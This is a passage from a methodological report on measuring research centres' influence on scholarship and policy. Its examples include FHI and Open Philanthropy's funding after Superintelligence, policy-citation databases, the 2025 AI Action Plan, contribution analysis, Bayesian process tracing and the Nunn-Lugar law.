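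Sundaram and Mani do not report how often outsiders cite the centres. Shared references show which papers resemble each other, but not who influenced whom. To find out, an assessor could list everything that cites Bostrom's 2002 article and remove documents by anyone who has worked for, taken money from or written with the four organisations. The assessor could then read a sample of the rest to see how many use the article and how many only mention it.

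The counts are least useful for AI safety, the research on how to keep AI systems reliable and under human control. Jehn and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found only a small fraction of this research in ordinary academic publications. Much of the rest appears on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum. A researcher at an AI company can also spend years making models follow instructions without writing the words "existential risk". The OpenAlex search ended in July 2024, so it cannot show how large AI safety research was in 2025 or 2026, or whether universities, companies or charities now produce most of it. A better count would use technical search terms, include preprints, forum posts and company reports, and record who employed and paid each author. Employers and funders matter because a topic that companies pay their own researchers to study has spread further than one that depends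 on the founders' own donors.

### *Superintelligence* and the $115 million

In a 2021 case study, the University of Oxford reported that Open Philanthropy had committed $114,813,767 since 2015 to projects on the risks of advanced AI. Oxford gives this as an example of the funding that followed Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which argues that AI far more capable than people could escape their control. This claim is unusually easy to test because Open Philanthropy has explained its reasoning in public. Oxford's evidence is two documents by Open Philanthropy and an email from one of its programme officers, who wrote that Bostrom's work had fed directly into the funder's decisions.

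Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) gives a detailed account of how Holden Karnofsky, who ran the organisation, changed his view of AI risk. He had known the basic argument since 2007, when people he met told him about Bostrom's earlier case for reducing existential risk and about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation that had long warned about AI. He was not persuaded, mainly because hardly any recognised experts supported MIRI, and he assumed that the experts had good counterarguments. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and began to suspect that their colleagues had simply not taken an interest. Open Philanthropy started to investigate in January 2014. By June, Karnofsky guessed that the lack of work on AI risk was a mistake, and he hoped to make it a priority.

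The book came out that summer, and Karnofsky describes its publication and the general reaction to it as the "most dramatic update" in his thinking about the missing experts. He had skimmed the book beforehand and found its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, public figures praised it, the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem, and Karnofsky found the critics' objections weak. Other people's reactions to the book thus persuaded him more than its arguments, most of which he already knew.

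Karnofsky also credits a conference on AI risk in early 2015, which he calls "another major update". FHI staff took part, but a separate organisation, the Future of Life Institute, ran it. He also cites rapid progress in machine learning, improvements at MIRI and his growing respect for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. For a while he wondered whether the book's success had made the cause less promising, because other donors might now take it up.

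Open Philanthropy's first report on the subject, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, fits this account. It recommended the book in 2015 without endorsing all of its arguments, and stated that staff were already broadly familiar with the case for concern when they began. In a later post with the same main title, Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority because it was important, neglected and reasonably tractable.

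This is strong evidence that the book contributed. The person who changed his mind wrote it himself, four years before Oxford asked for a testimonial, and admitted that he had been wrong. But it doesn't justify crediting the book with the whole $115 million. Open Philanthropy was already investigating AI risk and leaning towards it, so the book may mainly have brought the decision forward or increased the sum. Oxford is fairly careful to claim only that the book "helped to catalyse" a conversation that led to more funding, but giving such a precise figure could lead readers to assume more.

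The total also covers very different kinds of work. It almost certainly includes the $30 million grant, about a quarter of the whole, described in Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, noted at the time that OpenAI mostly worked on advancing the state of the art in AI. Someone who thinks faster progress makes AI more dangerous might count that grant against the book, which may also have helped to inspire AI companies. The chapter *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* discusses the same tension in the work of donors who try to make AI safer through the laboratories making it more powerful. It also finds these donors unusually focused on technical questions at the expense of social ones.

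Some of the money went back to FHI. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of about $2 million to the institute as part of its work on AI risk. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, considered *Superintelligence* FHI's most significant output so far. He had co-written an FHI report in 2014, so FHI may have influenced the funder through its former collaborators as well as the book. Outsiders would find that kind of influence hard to see, and Beckstead's connection to FHI makes Open Philanthropy's praise for the institute less independent than it looks.

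Once a funder is convinced, its grants can produce growth that then shows up in other measures. Open Philanthropy has run several calls for proposals to increase the number of people working on AI risk. Such grants are meant to produce more researchers and papers, so an assessor who counts the grants, the new posts and the resulting papers as three separate successes is counting one funding decision three times.

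### What FHI left behind

FHI operated for almost nineteen years, and its closure makes it possible to see which of its influences on research survived without it. Sandberg warns that his final report is neither unbiased nor complete. The successes he describes are mostly ideas and organisations. Several terms from FHI's researchers have become common, including "information hazard" (true information that could do harm if it spread) and the "unilateralist's curse". The curse arises when any one of many well-meaning people can release something dangerous. A single misjudgement is enough to release it, so the risk rises with the number of people. Authors are unlikely to use these terms by accident, which makes them easier to trace through other people's papers than "existential risk". FHI also pioneered systematic surveys of AI researchers about when they expect major advances, and other groups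 now conduct them too.

Several organisations grew out of FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its administrator, became the founding executive director of CSER. This supports Oxford's claim to have inspired the Cambridge centre much better than anything in Oxford's 2014 case study does. GovAI began as an FHI team and left the university in 2021. The group blog Overcoming Bias, which FHI started in 2006, led to the forum LessWrong, where much early discussion of AI risk took place. FHI offered a second contract to perhaps 30% of the people it hired, so many of those it trained soon took their ideas elsewhere.

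Sandberg writes that FHI was not the only early actor on many of these topics, and that people in its wider network often did most of the work of building the field. He adds that many of the successor organisations have different goals. A count of institutes would therefore overstate FHI's influence if it gave FHI full credit for each one.

His list of failures is short and almost entirely administrative. FHI put too little effort into university politics, made serious mistakes in how it communicated with the rest of Oxford, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew to about 40 staff. He lists no research idea that proved wrong or harmful.

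In a 2021 paper summarised by Jehn and colleagues, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to the definitions, philosophy and methods of existential-risk research. They think the field relies too much on technological solutions and a narrow group of experts, and should make its policy advice more democratic. In a book from the same year, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods add that the field is too open to authoritarian solutions and too dependent on probability theory. These criticisms concern the whole field, but FHI did more than any other centre to shape its ideas. Kemp works at CSER and co-wrote the count of the literature, so some of the strongest criticism comes from inside the field. That is a reasonably good sign for the field's health, and it means that the number of papers is a poor guide to how many researchers agree with the founders.

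In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a sympathetic funder, judged that much of FHI's most valuable work came from Bostrom, that its junior researchers had little guidance, and that its technical knowledge of machine learning and biotechnology was somewhat limited. If so, extra money might have added less than FHI's record suggested. Open Philanthropy nevertheless made a much larger grant of £13.3 million in 2018.

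Much of that grant was never spent. According to Sandberg, the Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged, had too few administrators to handle the hiring, and in 2020 it stopped FHI from hiring or raising funds. He recalls that getting a small grant paid into FHI's account once took 308 emails after the funder and the university had approved it. Lead researchers and junior staff left. In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

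That is one side of a dispute, and an assessor should ask the Faculty for its own account. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* attributes the closure to a 2023 controversy involving Bostrom, which Sandberg leaves out of his history of the final years. The controversy may have hastened the closure, but it cannot have caused a hiring freeze that began three years earlier.

The closure is weak evidence about FHI's influence on research, since neither explanation depends on whether other researchers used its work. Research on the subject also continued at Oxford. In March 2025, Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* recorded a grant of about $5.4 million over four years for students and researchers at Oxford to work on technical questions in AI governance. Open Philanthropy recommended the grant, so it shows that the funder's interest outlasted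 FHI, but not that the work could continue at Oxford without that funder.

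## Counting traces in government documents and asking officials

Officials cite research far less often than academics do. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a collection of 17.5 million policy documents from around the world, only 4.7% of government documents cited any research and only 7.4% cited another policy document, such as a think-tank report. A centre can therefore influence a policy without being cited, and an assessor who finds five citations needs to know whether that is many or few.

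### How to count mentions

The assessor should choose the documents before searching them for the centre's name, because a centre's own list of citations contains only its successes. For the imaginary centre that wants governments to license dangerous virus research, the assessor could collect every bill, consultation paper, committee report and official guideline on laboratory safety from the past five years. That might produce 60 documents.

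The search should cover the centre's current and former names, its researchers, the titles of its reports and any unusual terms it has coined. The assessor then reads each mention in context and classifies it. A mention is decorative if an editor could delete it without affecting the argument. It is supporting if the document relies on the centre's work for a point that other sources could have supplied. It is decisive if the document takes a specific option, figure or wording from the centre and gives no other source for it. Even a decisive mention is evidence only of influence on the text, since a civil servant may have added the footnote after the minister had decided.

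Two people should classify the mentions separately and compare their results. Even finding citations takes some judgement. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) had four people mark the citations in six comments on American AI policy. Their agreement about the location of each citation was 0.71, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People would probably agree less about why an official cited something.

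Suppose the centre appears in nine of the 60 documents, and six of the mentions are decorative, two supporting and one decisive. To judge that result, the assessor repeats the search for organisations of similar size that work on the same subject. If a rival with half the staff has five supporting mentions, the centre's nine look less impressive. RAND would make a poor comparison because it works mostly on government commissions.

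### What citation databases find and miss

Overton, a commercial index launched in 2019, automates the search. Szomszor and Adie explain how it works in *Overton* (2022); Adie is on the company's staff. The software downloads documents from the websites of selected governments, international bodies, think tanks and charities, and extracts the references. It then looks up academic references in Crossref, a registry of publications, and looks up references to policy documents among those already in Overton.

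This method favours journal articles, which nearly always have an entry in Crossref. A report that a centre publishes on its own website often has none, and Overton can then match it only if Overton indexes the centre as a source, so an assessor should check this first. Murat and colleagues also found that 40% of the documents are American and 67% are in English, that coverage before 2009 is thin, and that the software often misses references in Chinese or Japanese. A centre that advised the Japanese government could, for purely technical reasons, look less influential than one that advised the British government.

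Overton also counts think tanks' own reports as policy documents. Of these reports, 38% cite another policy document, compared with 7.4% of government documents, so a centre with many "policy citations" may be cited mostly by other think tanks. Assessors can filter out think tank citations by source. They should also allow for the subject, because documents on health and the economy cite research much more often than documents on law do, so a centre that works on treaties should expect fewer citations than one that works on pandemics.

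To test whether citations track influence, Szomszor and Adie compared them with the policy influence that British academics had reported for 67,702 publicly funded projects. The correlation was 0.42, so citations account for about 18% of the variation in reported influence. For projects funded by the Arts and Humanities Research Council, the correlation was only 0.26. Small differences in citation counts mean little. Among articles published between 2010 and 2014 that policy documents cite, 58% have exactly one citation, so a second citation lifts an article above most of the others.

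Uncredited use is a bigger gap. The working group behind *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) received more than 60 submissions on its draft and explained how it had used them, but did not reveal who had suggested what, so a centre could have changed the report without being cited. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) examined a 2017 decision on internet regulation in which the US Federal Communications Commission, unusually, cited individual public comments by number. The researchers' software, which matched texts by meaning, recovered 88% of the links that an earlier study had drawn from those citations. It also found about nine times as many further responses to comments that the commission had not cited. This was one unusual case, with some 25 million comments, but it suggests that explicit citations can be a small fraction of all responses to comments.

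Overton can't trace private briefings or classified papers, which matters especially for work on biological weapons or military AI. A centre can recover part of this evidence itself by asking officials for the "action notes" of a meeting, which list what the government decided to do afterwards. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, a guide for researchers by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, recommends this. An assessor can also file a freedom-of-information request, as Tran and colleagues did for comments that agencies had not published, though this won't release classified papers.

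### Think tanks in American policy documents

*The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, a working draft by Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), uses Overton to study about two million American policy documents from 1998 to September 2021. It divides the 81,163 policy documents cited by federal, state and city bodies into those that cited at least one scientific publication and those that cited none. Think tanks were the largest source of the documents that cited science, ahead of other government bodies and intergovernmental organisations. The documents that cited no science came mostly from other parts of government.

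Murat and colleagues' worldwide figures suggest that a larger supply of documents citing science doesn't explain why think tanks come first. Think tanks produced 6.0% of the documents in Overton, and 31.0% of those cite research, which makes 1.9% of the index. Governments produced 85.7%, and 4.7% of those cite research, which makes 4.0% of the index. Unless the United States is very different, officials had about twice as many research-citing documents from governments as from think tanks to choose from, yet they cited think tanks more. This is good evidence that American officials use think-tank work. It doesn't show that the science was sound, since a document needed only one scientific reference to be counted.

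Citation counts also don't show that think tanks changed any decisions. Kim and colleagues found that congressional committees cited left-leaning think tanks more when Democrats controlled the chamber and right-leaning ones more when Republicans did, especially in the House. The pattern held after they allowed for subject and for trends over time, though they describe their results as associations, not causes. A think tank's reports do not become better or worse when the majority changes, so committees probably choose many of their sources because they already agree with them. The National Research Council's term for this is tactical use.

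Citations from both parties are therefore better evidence than the same number from one, but they are rare. In an earlier study that Tran and colleagues summarise, only 5% of the scientific papers cited by partisan think tanks and congressional committees were cited by both sides.

Federal agencies have another reason to cite work that did not influence them. Tran and colleagues describe Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When an agency cited a public comment, the binding text stayed the same about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups, and Love argues that they did so to protect the rule in court.

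The period Kim and colleagues studied ended more than a year before ChatGPT's release and about two years before President Biden's executive order on AI, so their figures cannot show whom officials cited in most American AI policy.

### Newer counts for AI

Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and counted the evidence that each comment cited. Comments from businesses cited less evidence than others of the same length, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and law. A handful of organisations produced over half of the self-citations, so an assessor who searches the comments for a centre's name should leave out the centre's own. The study did not measure whether regulators used the evidence.

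Spangher and colleagues measured use more directly, though for regulation in general. They collected 42.3 million comments on rules from 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026 and used language models to match them with the final rules. Where they matched a comment to a clause that the agency later revised, the agency had adopted the commenter's wording in 10.8% of cases and the idea, in different words, in another 11.8%. For newly added clauses, the figures were 26% and 32%. Human checkers confirmed 80% of a sample of the labels for adopted wording, so the method is useful for finding likely cases, but someone should then read them. Even where the wording is the same, several commenters may have proposed it.

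Testimony is easy to count because committees publish their witness lists. But as with the recommendations that Oxford credits to FHI, someone has to compare what each witness proposed with what the committee adopted.

Two or three mentions in government documents may be a fairly good result for a university centre, since even White House documents may get few. In 2022 the White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for protecting people from harmful uses of AI. *Who Followed the Blueprint?* (2024) searched federal departments' public documents and found that only Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs had mentioned the Blueprint by name. The Defense Department had its own AI principles, but it had announced its plan for them in 2018, before the Blueprint. The study concluded that executive orders and public concern after ChatGPT's release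 had probably done more to make departments act.

### Matching recommendations to the 2025 AI Action Plan

When officials don't cite their sources, an assessor can compare a centre's recommendations with the text that the government adopted. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a good test, because the White House had asked for suggestions and published them before the plan came out. According to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), by the think tank IFP, the White House received 10,068 submissions, 721 of them from organisations. IFP used AI to extract 4,784 separate recommendations from the submissions and put them in a public database. The plan is only advisory, so a match shows that officials endorsed an idea, not that they carried it out.

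Several organisations soon found their own ideas in the plan. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Stephenson, Langevin and colleagues, 2025) notes that a proposed "toolbox" to help agencies buy AI "closely mirrors" the federation's recommendation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* links the same toolbox to an argument in its author's submission. *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, by the AI company Anthropic, makes a broader claim that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" the company's response. "Mirrors" and "reflect" suggest that the organisations influenced the plan, but strictly mean only that the plan resembles what they proposed.

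The toolbox is weak evidence for any of them, because standard procedures for buying AI were a common request. IFP counted 476 recommendations on how the government buys AI. Just Security compared submissions and found that most complained about how slowly federal agencies were adopting AI. The Hill likewise found that the industry's proposals largely overlapped. Critics had a rival explanation for the whole plan. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute compared it to "a wish list from Silicon Valley" in the institute's *How the White House AI plan helps and hurts*.

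The federation has a stronger case on "focused research organisations", a much less common idea than better procurement. These organisations tackle scientific problems that need a large team but won't soon make a profit. The federation first published on them in 2020, and Stephenson and colleagues believe the plan is the government's first explicit endorsement of the model. But such organisations had raised over $100 million from philanthropists by the time of the plan, so officials could have heard of them from the organisations themselves or their donors.

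Unusual recommendations are better evidence of influence than common ones. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% chance that officials used a centre's submission, and a 90% chance that a given recommendation would appear in the plan if they did. If many others asked for the same thing, it might have a 60% chance of appearing even if officials didn't use the submission. Finding it in the plan then raises the probability that they used the submission from 10% to only 14%. If the recommendation is so unusual that it would otherwise have had a 3% chance of appearing, finding it raises the probability to 77%. The assessor has to guess these numbers, but 14% and 77% are far enough apart that the comparison would hold even if the guesses were fairly bad.

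A match may also arise because the centre adapted its proposals to the government. Rios Rojas and colleagues list knowing how to present proposals "in a palatable way" among the skills researchers need. A centre that follows this sensible advice will recommend more of what officials already want. The administration had made "AI dominance" its aim in January 2025, before it asked for comments, so anyone writing a submission knew roughly what it would welcome. To check for this, an assessor can look for the same idea in the centre's work from before the election and in officials' earlier speeches.

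The count should also include failures. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the plan with organisations' submissions in *AI in every home*. Calls for AI education and more electricity for data centres had succeeded, but the plan left out copyright, a national privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses, which were among the most common concerns. Few organisations had asked for its campaign against "woke AI". Stephenson and colleagues also list several parts of the plan that went against the federation's advice, which makes their claims of success easier to believe.

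A fairer test would be to take all of a centre's recommendations, count how many the plan adopted, and do the same for a random sample of recommendations from IFP's database. If the plan adopted eight of the centre's 20 recommendations and seven of 20 random ones, the matches would give no reason to think that officials gave the centre special attention.

### Rankings by public profile

Governments rarely cite think tanks, so think tanks often measure publicity instead. At the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, Clark and Roodman built one of the more careful rankings (*Measuring Think Tank Performance*, 2013). It combines social media followers, links from other websites, web traffic, media mentions and scholarly citations, and adjusts for spending so that a small centre can do well.

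The Center acknowledged that it was ranking itself alongside its competitors, and that its emphasis on publicity might favour it. It came second of 23 development think tanks after scores were adjusted for spending, as its president reported in Center for Global Development's *Bragging by the President* (2013). The Center was clear that the index measured profile and not influence. Its blog post introducing the index, Center for Global Development (2013), adds that some think tanks succeed "precisely by flying below the radar".

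Rankings based on expert opinion can give very different results. In an early version of the index, Center for Global Development staff found that the Cato Institute had the highest profile per dollar, but it ranked 14th in a well-known survey of experts. Brookings, the survey's "Think Tank of the Year", came seventh of 18 on profile. The survey may capture qualities that web traffic does not, or the experts may have named institutions they had heard of.

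For existential-risk centres, publicity can conflict with the work. A biosecurity researcher who finds a dangerous gap in the rules for ordering DNA should probably tell officials privately, and would get no credit for it in such an index. It is also hard to decide whose publicity to count. In an article for On Think Tanks, the index's designers asked whether to include the profiles of individual experts, who may have several employers and often move. Much of the attention FHI received went to Bostrom, so counting his profile could have greatly changed its ranking.

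### What officials can tell an assessor

Interviews can uncover influence that left no public trace. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology, for 30 to 80 minutes each, between late 2019 and 2020. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and the rest came from civil society groups and companies. The researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into four themes. Interviewees doubted that existing institutions could cope with a global catastrophe, and were realistic about short-term budgets and national interests. But they thought individuals could make a difference, and some placed more hope in scientists, funders and companies than in governments.

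A search of documents would miss the kinds of influence that two interviewees described. One, who tries to influence legislators, persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress to take catastrophic risk seriously. He helped the aide change a few words in a directive, and a significant sum went to research on ethics as a result. He recalled that the member didn't really care about the issue. The other, who had long experience at the UN, thought the most influential thing they ever did might be a chance conversation with someone who later manages a sovereign wealth fund, "but I'll never know".

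Keyword searches can miss a centre's influence because officials who take its advice may drop its vocabulary. One interviewee warned that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another hoped that in a few years he could mention existential risk to a general without looking like a "doomsday prepper". An assessor should therefore ask officials what they called the idea inside government.

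Nathan and Hyams studied how policymakers see the risks and did not test whether any centre had influenced them. They started with trusted contacts, who introduced them to others. This gave them access to some very senior people, but it probably also favoured people who get on well with academics. They do not claim that their findings apply to policymakers in general. Many of the interviewees also try to change policy for a living, which gives them a reason to believe that individuals can change it.

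The guide by Rios Rojas and colleagues describes the same work from the centre's side, and its evidence comes mostly from CSER staff. They surveyed nine CSER experts, interviewed six, and held a focus group with 26. The only outsiders they interviewed were a go-between who connects scientists with officials and a policymaker. The six examples of successful engagement draw only on the interviews with staff and the go-between. Rios Rojas and colleagues wrote the guide to teach researchers how to approach officials, and they acknowledge that credit can be hard to claim and that officials sometimes never use the advice. But they list the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation among the achievements such work can bring, without explaining what CSER contributed. That body also resembles what MPs recommended after hearing from FHI, so an assessor would need to ask the officials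 who set it up what part each centre played.

Officials' answers need as much care as the centre's claims. An official who confidently recalls a meeting five years later may be drawing more on the centre's publicity than on the meeting itself. Officials may also give credit to be polite to a researcher they like, or because they hope to work at the centre one day. Governments, too, can give credit out of politeness. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compared how three countries used public comments on AI policy, reports that Colombia's government said citizens' feedback had "improved" its AI plan. But the final version came out six days after the consultation closed and kept the draft's structure and content. Australia's government, by contrast, responded to particular submissions and linked people's concerns to specific measures, which an assessor can check.

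Officials may also have reasons to deny that anyone influenced them. Ministers want credit for popular laws, civil servants need to appear impartial, and neither group gains from telling a journalist that a charity funded by a few rich donors wrote part of a bill. Their denials are therefore weak evidence about a centre's influence, as are their thank-you letters. A statement against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence, such as when a rival organisation's staff concede that the centre had the idea first.

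Asking officials "How did our report help you?" invites a compliment. An outside interviewer could instead ask where the licensing clause came from, which options officials rejected and whose advice they found most useful, and mention the centre only at the end. The assessor, not the centre, should choose whom to interview, and should include people who opposed the policy and officials who have since left government. If an official names the centre unprompted, the interviewer should ask for an email or draft from the time.

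## Tracing how a particular policy came about

A citation, a clause that matches a centre's proposal, or an official's memory usually fits more than one account of how a decision came about. To choose between the accounts, an assessor has to reconstruct how the decision was made. Contribution analysis helps to identify which parts of a centre's account need evidence, and process tracing helps to judge how strongly each piece of evidence supports one account over another.

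### Contribution analysis

John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, devised contribution analysis for programmes that cannot be tested by experiment. In *Contribution Analysis*, Mayne (2008) has the evaluator start with a theory of change, which sets out the steps from the programme's work to its intended result and the assumptions behind each step. For the imaginary centre that wants governments to license dangerous virus research, the chain might run from a briefing to an official who reads it, then to a clause in a draft bill, a law and safer laboratories. One assumption is that the official reads the briefing while the draft can still be changed. One risk is that the official uses it only to show the minister that experts were consulted.

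Mayne accepts a claim that a centre contributed to a policy if four conditions are met: the expected chain of steps from the centre's work to the policy makes sense, and at least some of the main people involved agree with it; the centre did the work it planned; the expected steps then happened; and the evaluator has examined other influences and either ruled them out or acknowledged their share. Oxford and Cambridge wrote almost nothing about other influences in their case studies on existential risk.

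The work takes six steps. The evaluator states the question and decides how sure the answer needs to be, draws up the theory of change, collects the existing evidence, and writes a first version of the story to find its weakest links. The evaluator then gathers new evidence on those links through interviews and document requests, and rewrites the story, repeating the cycle if necessary. At the start, Mayne also asks whether an important contribution is plausible for a programme of that size. This check can mislead in policy work, because one well-timed briefing may matter more than a large programme.

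How much evidence a claim needs depends on what is already known about the causal chain. In a vaccination programme, it may be enough to show that nurses gave the injections, because earlier studies have established that the vaccine works. Mayne calls this minimalist contribution analysis. A centre can't rely on it, because no comparable research shows that briefings reliably change laws. It needs at least the next level, which requires evidence that its direct contacts changed what they did and that the centre influenced them. The most demanding level also requires evidence about later steps, such as whether laboratories became safer.

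Evaluators can use contribution analysis to judge whether it is reasonable to conclude that a programme made a difference, but not to measure how much of the result it caused, according to BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis*. *Making causal claims* (Mayne, 2012) defines a contribution as a necessary part of a package of causes that together were enough to produce the result. For example, a briefing, a laboratory accident and a willing minister might together lead to a law. The briefing contributed if the accident and the minister would not have been enough without it, even if a different package might have produced the same law later.

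BetterEvaluation describes how a team used this method to evaluate two forestry research centres in the Congo Basin. The team set out five ways in which research might have improved forest management, then interviewed 65 people, reviewed 130 documents and carried out three case studies. The centres had contributed most to national management standards, which determine how forestry rules work in practice, and to the criteria for certifying timber companies. An assessor of an existential-risk centre should likewise look at guidelines and technical standards, which attract less attention than laws and which fewer organisations try to influence.

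### The four tests of process tracing

Process tracing means testing rival explanations of one event against detailed evidence of how it unfolded. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) distinguishes four tests by whether passing them is necessary for accepting an explanation, sufficient, both or neither. The examples below concern the claim that the imaginary centre's briefing led the health ministry to include licensing in its bill.

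| Test | Example | If the assessor finds it | If it turns out to be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The minister spoke at the centre's conference | The claim gains a little support | The claim loses a little support |
| Hoop | The ministry received the briefing before licensing entered the draft | The claim survives | The claim fails |
| Smoking gun | An official's email proposes copying the scheme in the briefing | The email confirms the claim | The claim is somewhat weaker |
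| Doubly decisive | A complete drafting file shows that the clause came from the briefing and from nowhere else | The file confirms the claim and eliminates its rivals | The claim fails |

Hoop tests are the best place to start, because they take little work and failing one can end an investigation early. The first is usually a check of dates. Smoking guns are rare, and finding none proves little, since most officials who use a briefing never write an email about it. Collier warns against taking the four categories rigidly, because the value of a piece of evidence depends on what the assessor already knows and on how precisely the centre has worded its claim. A claim as vague as "the centre influenced the bill" would pass almost any hoop test.

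An assessor should test the rival explanations just as hard. If the health minister claims to have thought of licensing without help, there should be some trace of the idea from before the briefing arrived. The political scientist Sherry Zaks has pointed out that rival explanations don't always exclude one another, and Collier added this point to the article in 2019. The minister may have wanted licensing for years and still have needed the centre to explain how it could work. The assessor should then compare "the minister alone" with "the minister with the centre's help", and look for evidence that one predicts and the other does not.

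### Putting numbers on the evidence

Most evidence falls somewhere between a straw in the wind and a smoking gun. Bayes' rule, a theorem about how to revise a probability after learning something new, covers the whole range. In its odds form, the rule is:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false.

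Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that the centre mattered, so the odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. The assessor then finds a drafting note that is six times as likely to exist if the centre mattered as if it didn't. The new odds are 0.43 × 6, or about 2.57, which is a probability of 2.57 / 3.57 = 72%. The result depends heavily on the starting probability. The same note would raise 10% to 40%, and 50% to 86%, so the assessor should state the starting probability and let readers substitute their own.

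The rule also explains why failing a hoop test changes the estimate more than passing it, while the reverse is true of a smoking gun. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the ministry received the briefing in time if the centre mattered, and a 60% chance if it didn't. Finding that the briefing arrived in time raises the probability that the centre mattered from 30% to only 40%, but finding that it arrived too late cuts it to 5%. For the revealing email, the chances might be 20% if the centre mattered and 2% if it didn't. Finding the email raises the probability from 30% to 81%, while a thorough search that finds nothing lowers it only to 26%.

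The same evidence is easy to count twice. Two independent notes, each with a likelihood ratio of six, would raise a probability of 30% to 94%. But if the second note only repeats the first, it adds almost nothing and the probability stays at about 72%. This often happens with claims of influence, because a newspaper quotes the centre, an official remembers the article, and the centre then quotes the official.

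Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, suggest that Bayesian probability could bridge qualitative and quantitative research. Befani and Mayne, in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (2016), combined the two methods to evaluate a teaching programme for girls, and preferred the combination to either method alone. BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* describes how evaluators used a related technique on a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. In policy work the probabilities are mostly guesses, so 72% is no more precise than "probably". Writing them down is useful mainly because it makes the assessor ask how likely the evidence would be if the centre had done nothing.

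### Nunn-Lugar: the events of 1991

The Soviet Union had about 27,000 nuclear weapons when it began to fall apart in 1991. That November, Congress passed a law that let the Pentagon spend $400 million of its budget on helping the Soviets and their successors secure and destroy weapons. Americans call the programme Nunn-Lugar after its sponsors, senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican.

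Funders and centres often cite the Nunn-Lugar law as a success for policy research. The Commonwealth Club, a Californian forum for public debate, says the approach was conceived by a team of Harvard and Stanford scholars funded mainly by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a grant-making foundation. The leading scholars were Ashton Carter at Harvard and William Perry at Stanford, who both later became secretary of defence. Carnegie similarly says that Carter's study, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, "led to the development" of the law. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013) checked such claims against the memories of the people involved and against later research, including a National Defense University study and a doctoral thesis by Sara Kutchesfahani.

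Carnegie had supported work in this area since 1983, when it started a programme on avoiding nuclear war to revive the study of international security and build links between American and Soviet experts (Carnegie Corporation, 2012). The MacArthur Foundation, another large American funder, gave the Brookings Institution $5 million in 1989 for work that included cooperation on nuclear security. Carter and Perry often met Nunn and Lugar at Carnegie's events. So when the crisis came, the researchers had a nearly finished study and already knew the senators.

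The following dates come from Soskis's sources.

| 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | A coup against the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, fails. Nunn flies to Moscow and meets him. Les Aspin, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, proposes $1 billion in humanitarian aid |
| Autumn | Nunn and Aspin combine aid and weapons security in one amendment to a defence bill |
| About 24 October | Viktor Mikhailov, a Soviet deputy minister, asks a group of senators for help with storing and dismantling weapons |
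| 13 November | Nunn and Aspin withdraw their amendment because of strong opposition |
| 19 November | Carter briefs Nunn and Lugar, then helps their aides to start drafting a new bill |
| 21 November | Carter repeats the briefing for 16 senators over breakfast |
| 25 November | The Senate passes the Nunn-Lugar amendment by 86 votes to 8 |
| 12 December | President George H. W. Bush signs it into law |

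The participants remember some of this differently. Carter and Perry date the Senate vote to 28 November, which is very unlikely because that was Thanksgiving Day. They place the meeting of 19 November in Nunn's office, while Nunn and Lugar place it in Lugar's. Neither disagreement affects the question of influence, but a third, about timing, does. In a 1995 speech, Nunn recalled withdrawing the first amendment in late September and hearing Carter's report in early November.

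The National Defense University study puts only six days between the two events. If that is right, little else had time to change senators' minds. If the gap was several weeks, the Soviet Union's worsening condition becomes a much stronger rival explanation. The *Congressional Record*, which reports each day's debates, can settle when Nunn and Aspin gave up. Because a difference of a few weeks can change which explanation is more plausible, an assessor should take dates from documents of the time wherever possible, even when a witness is honest and was at the centre of events.

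### How much did the Harvard study matter?

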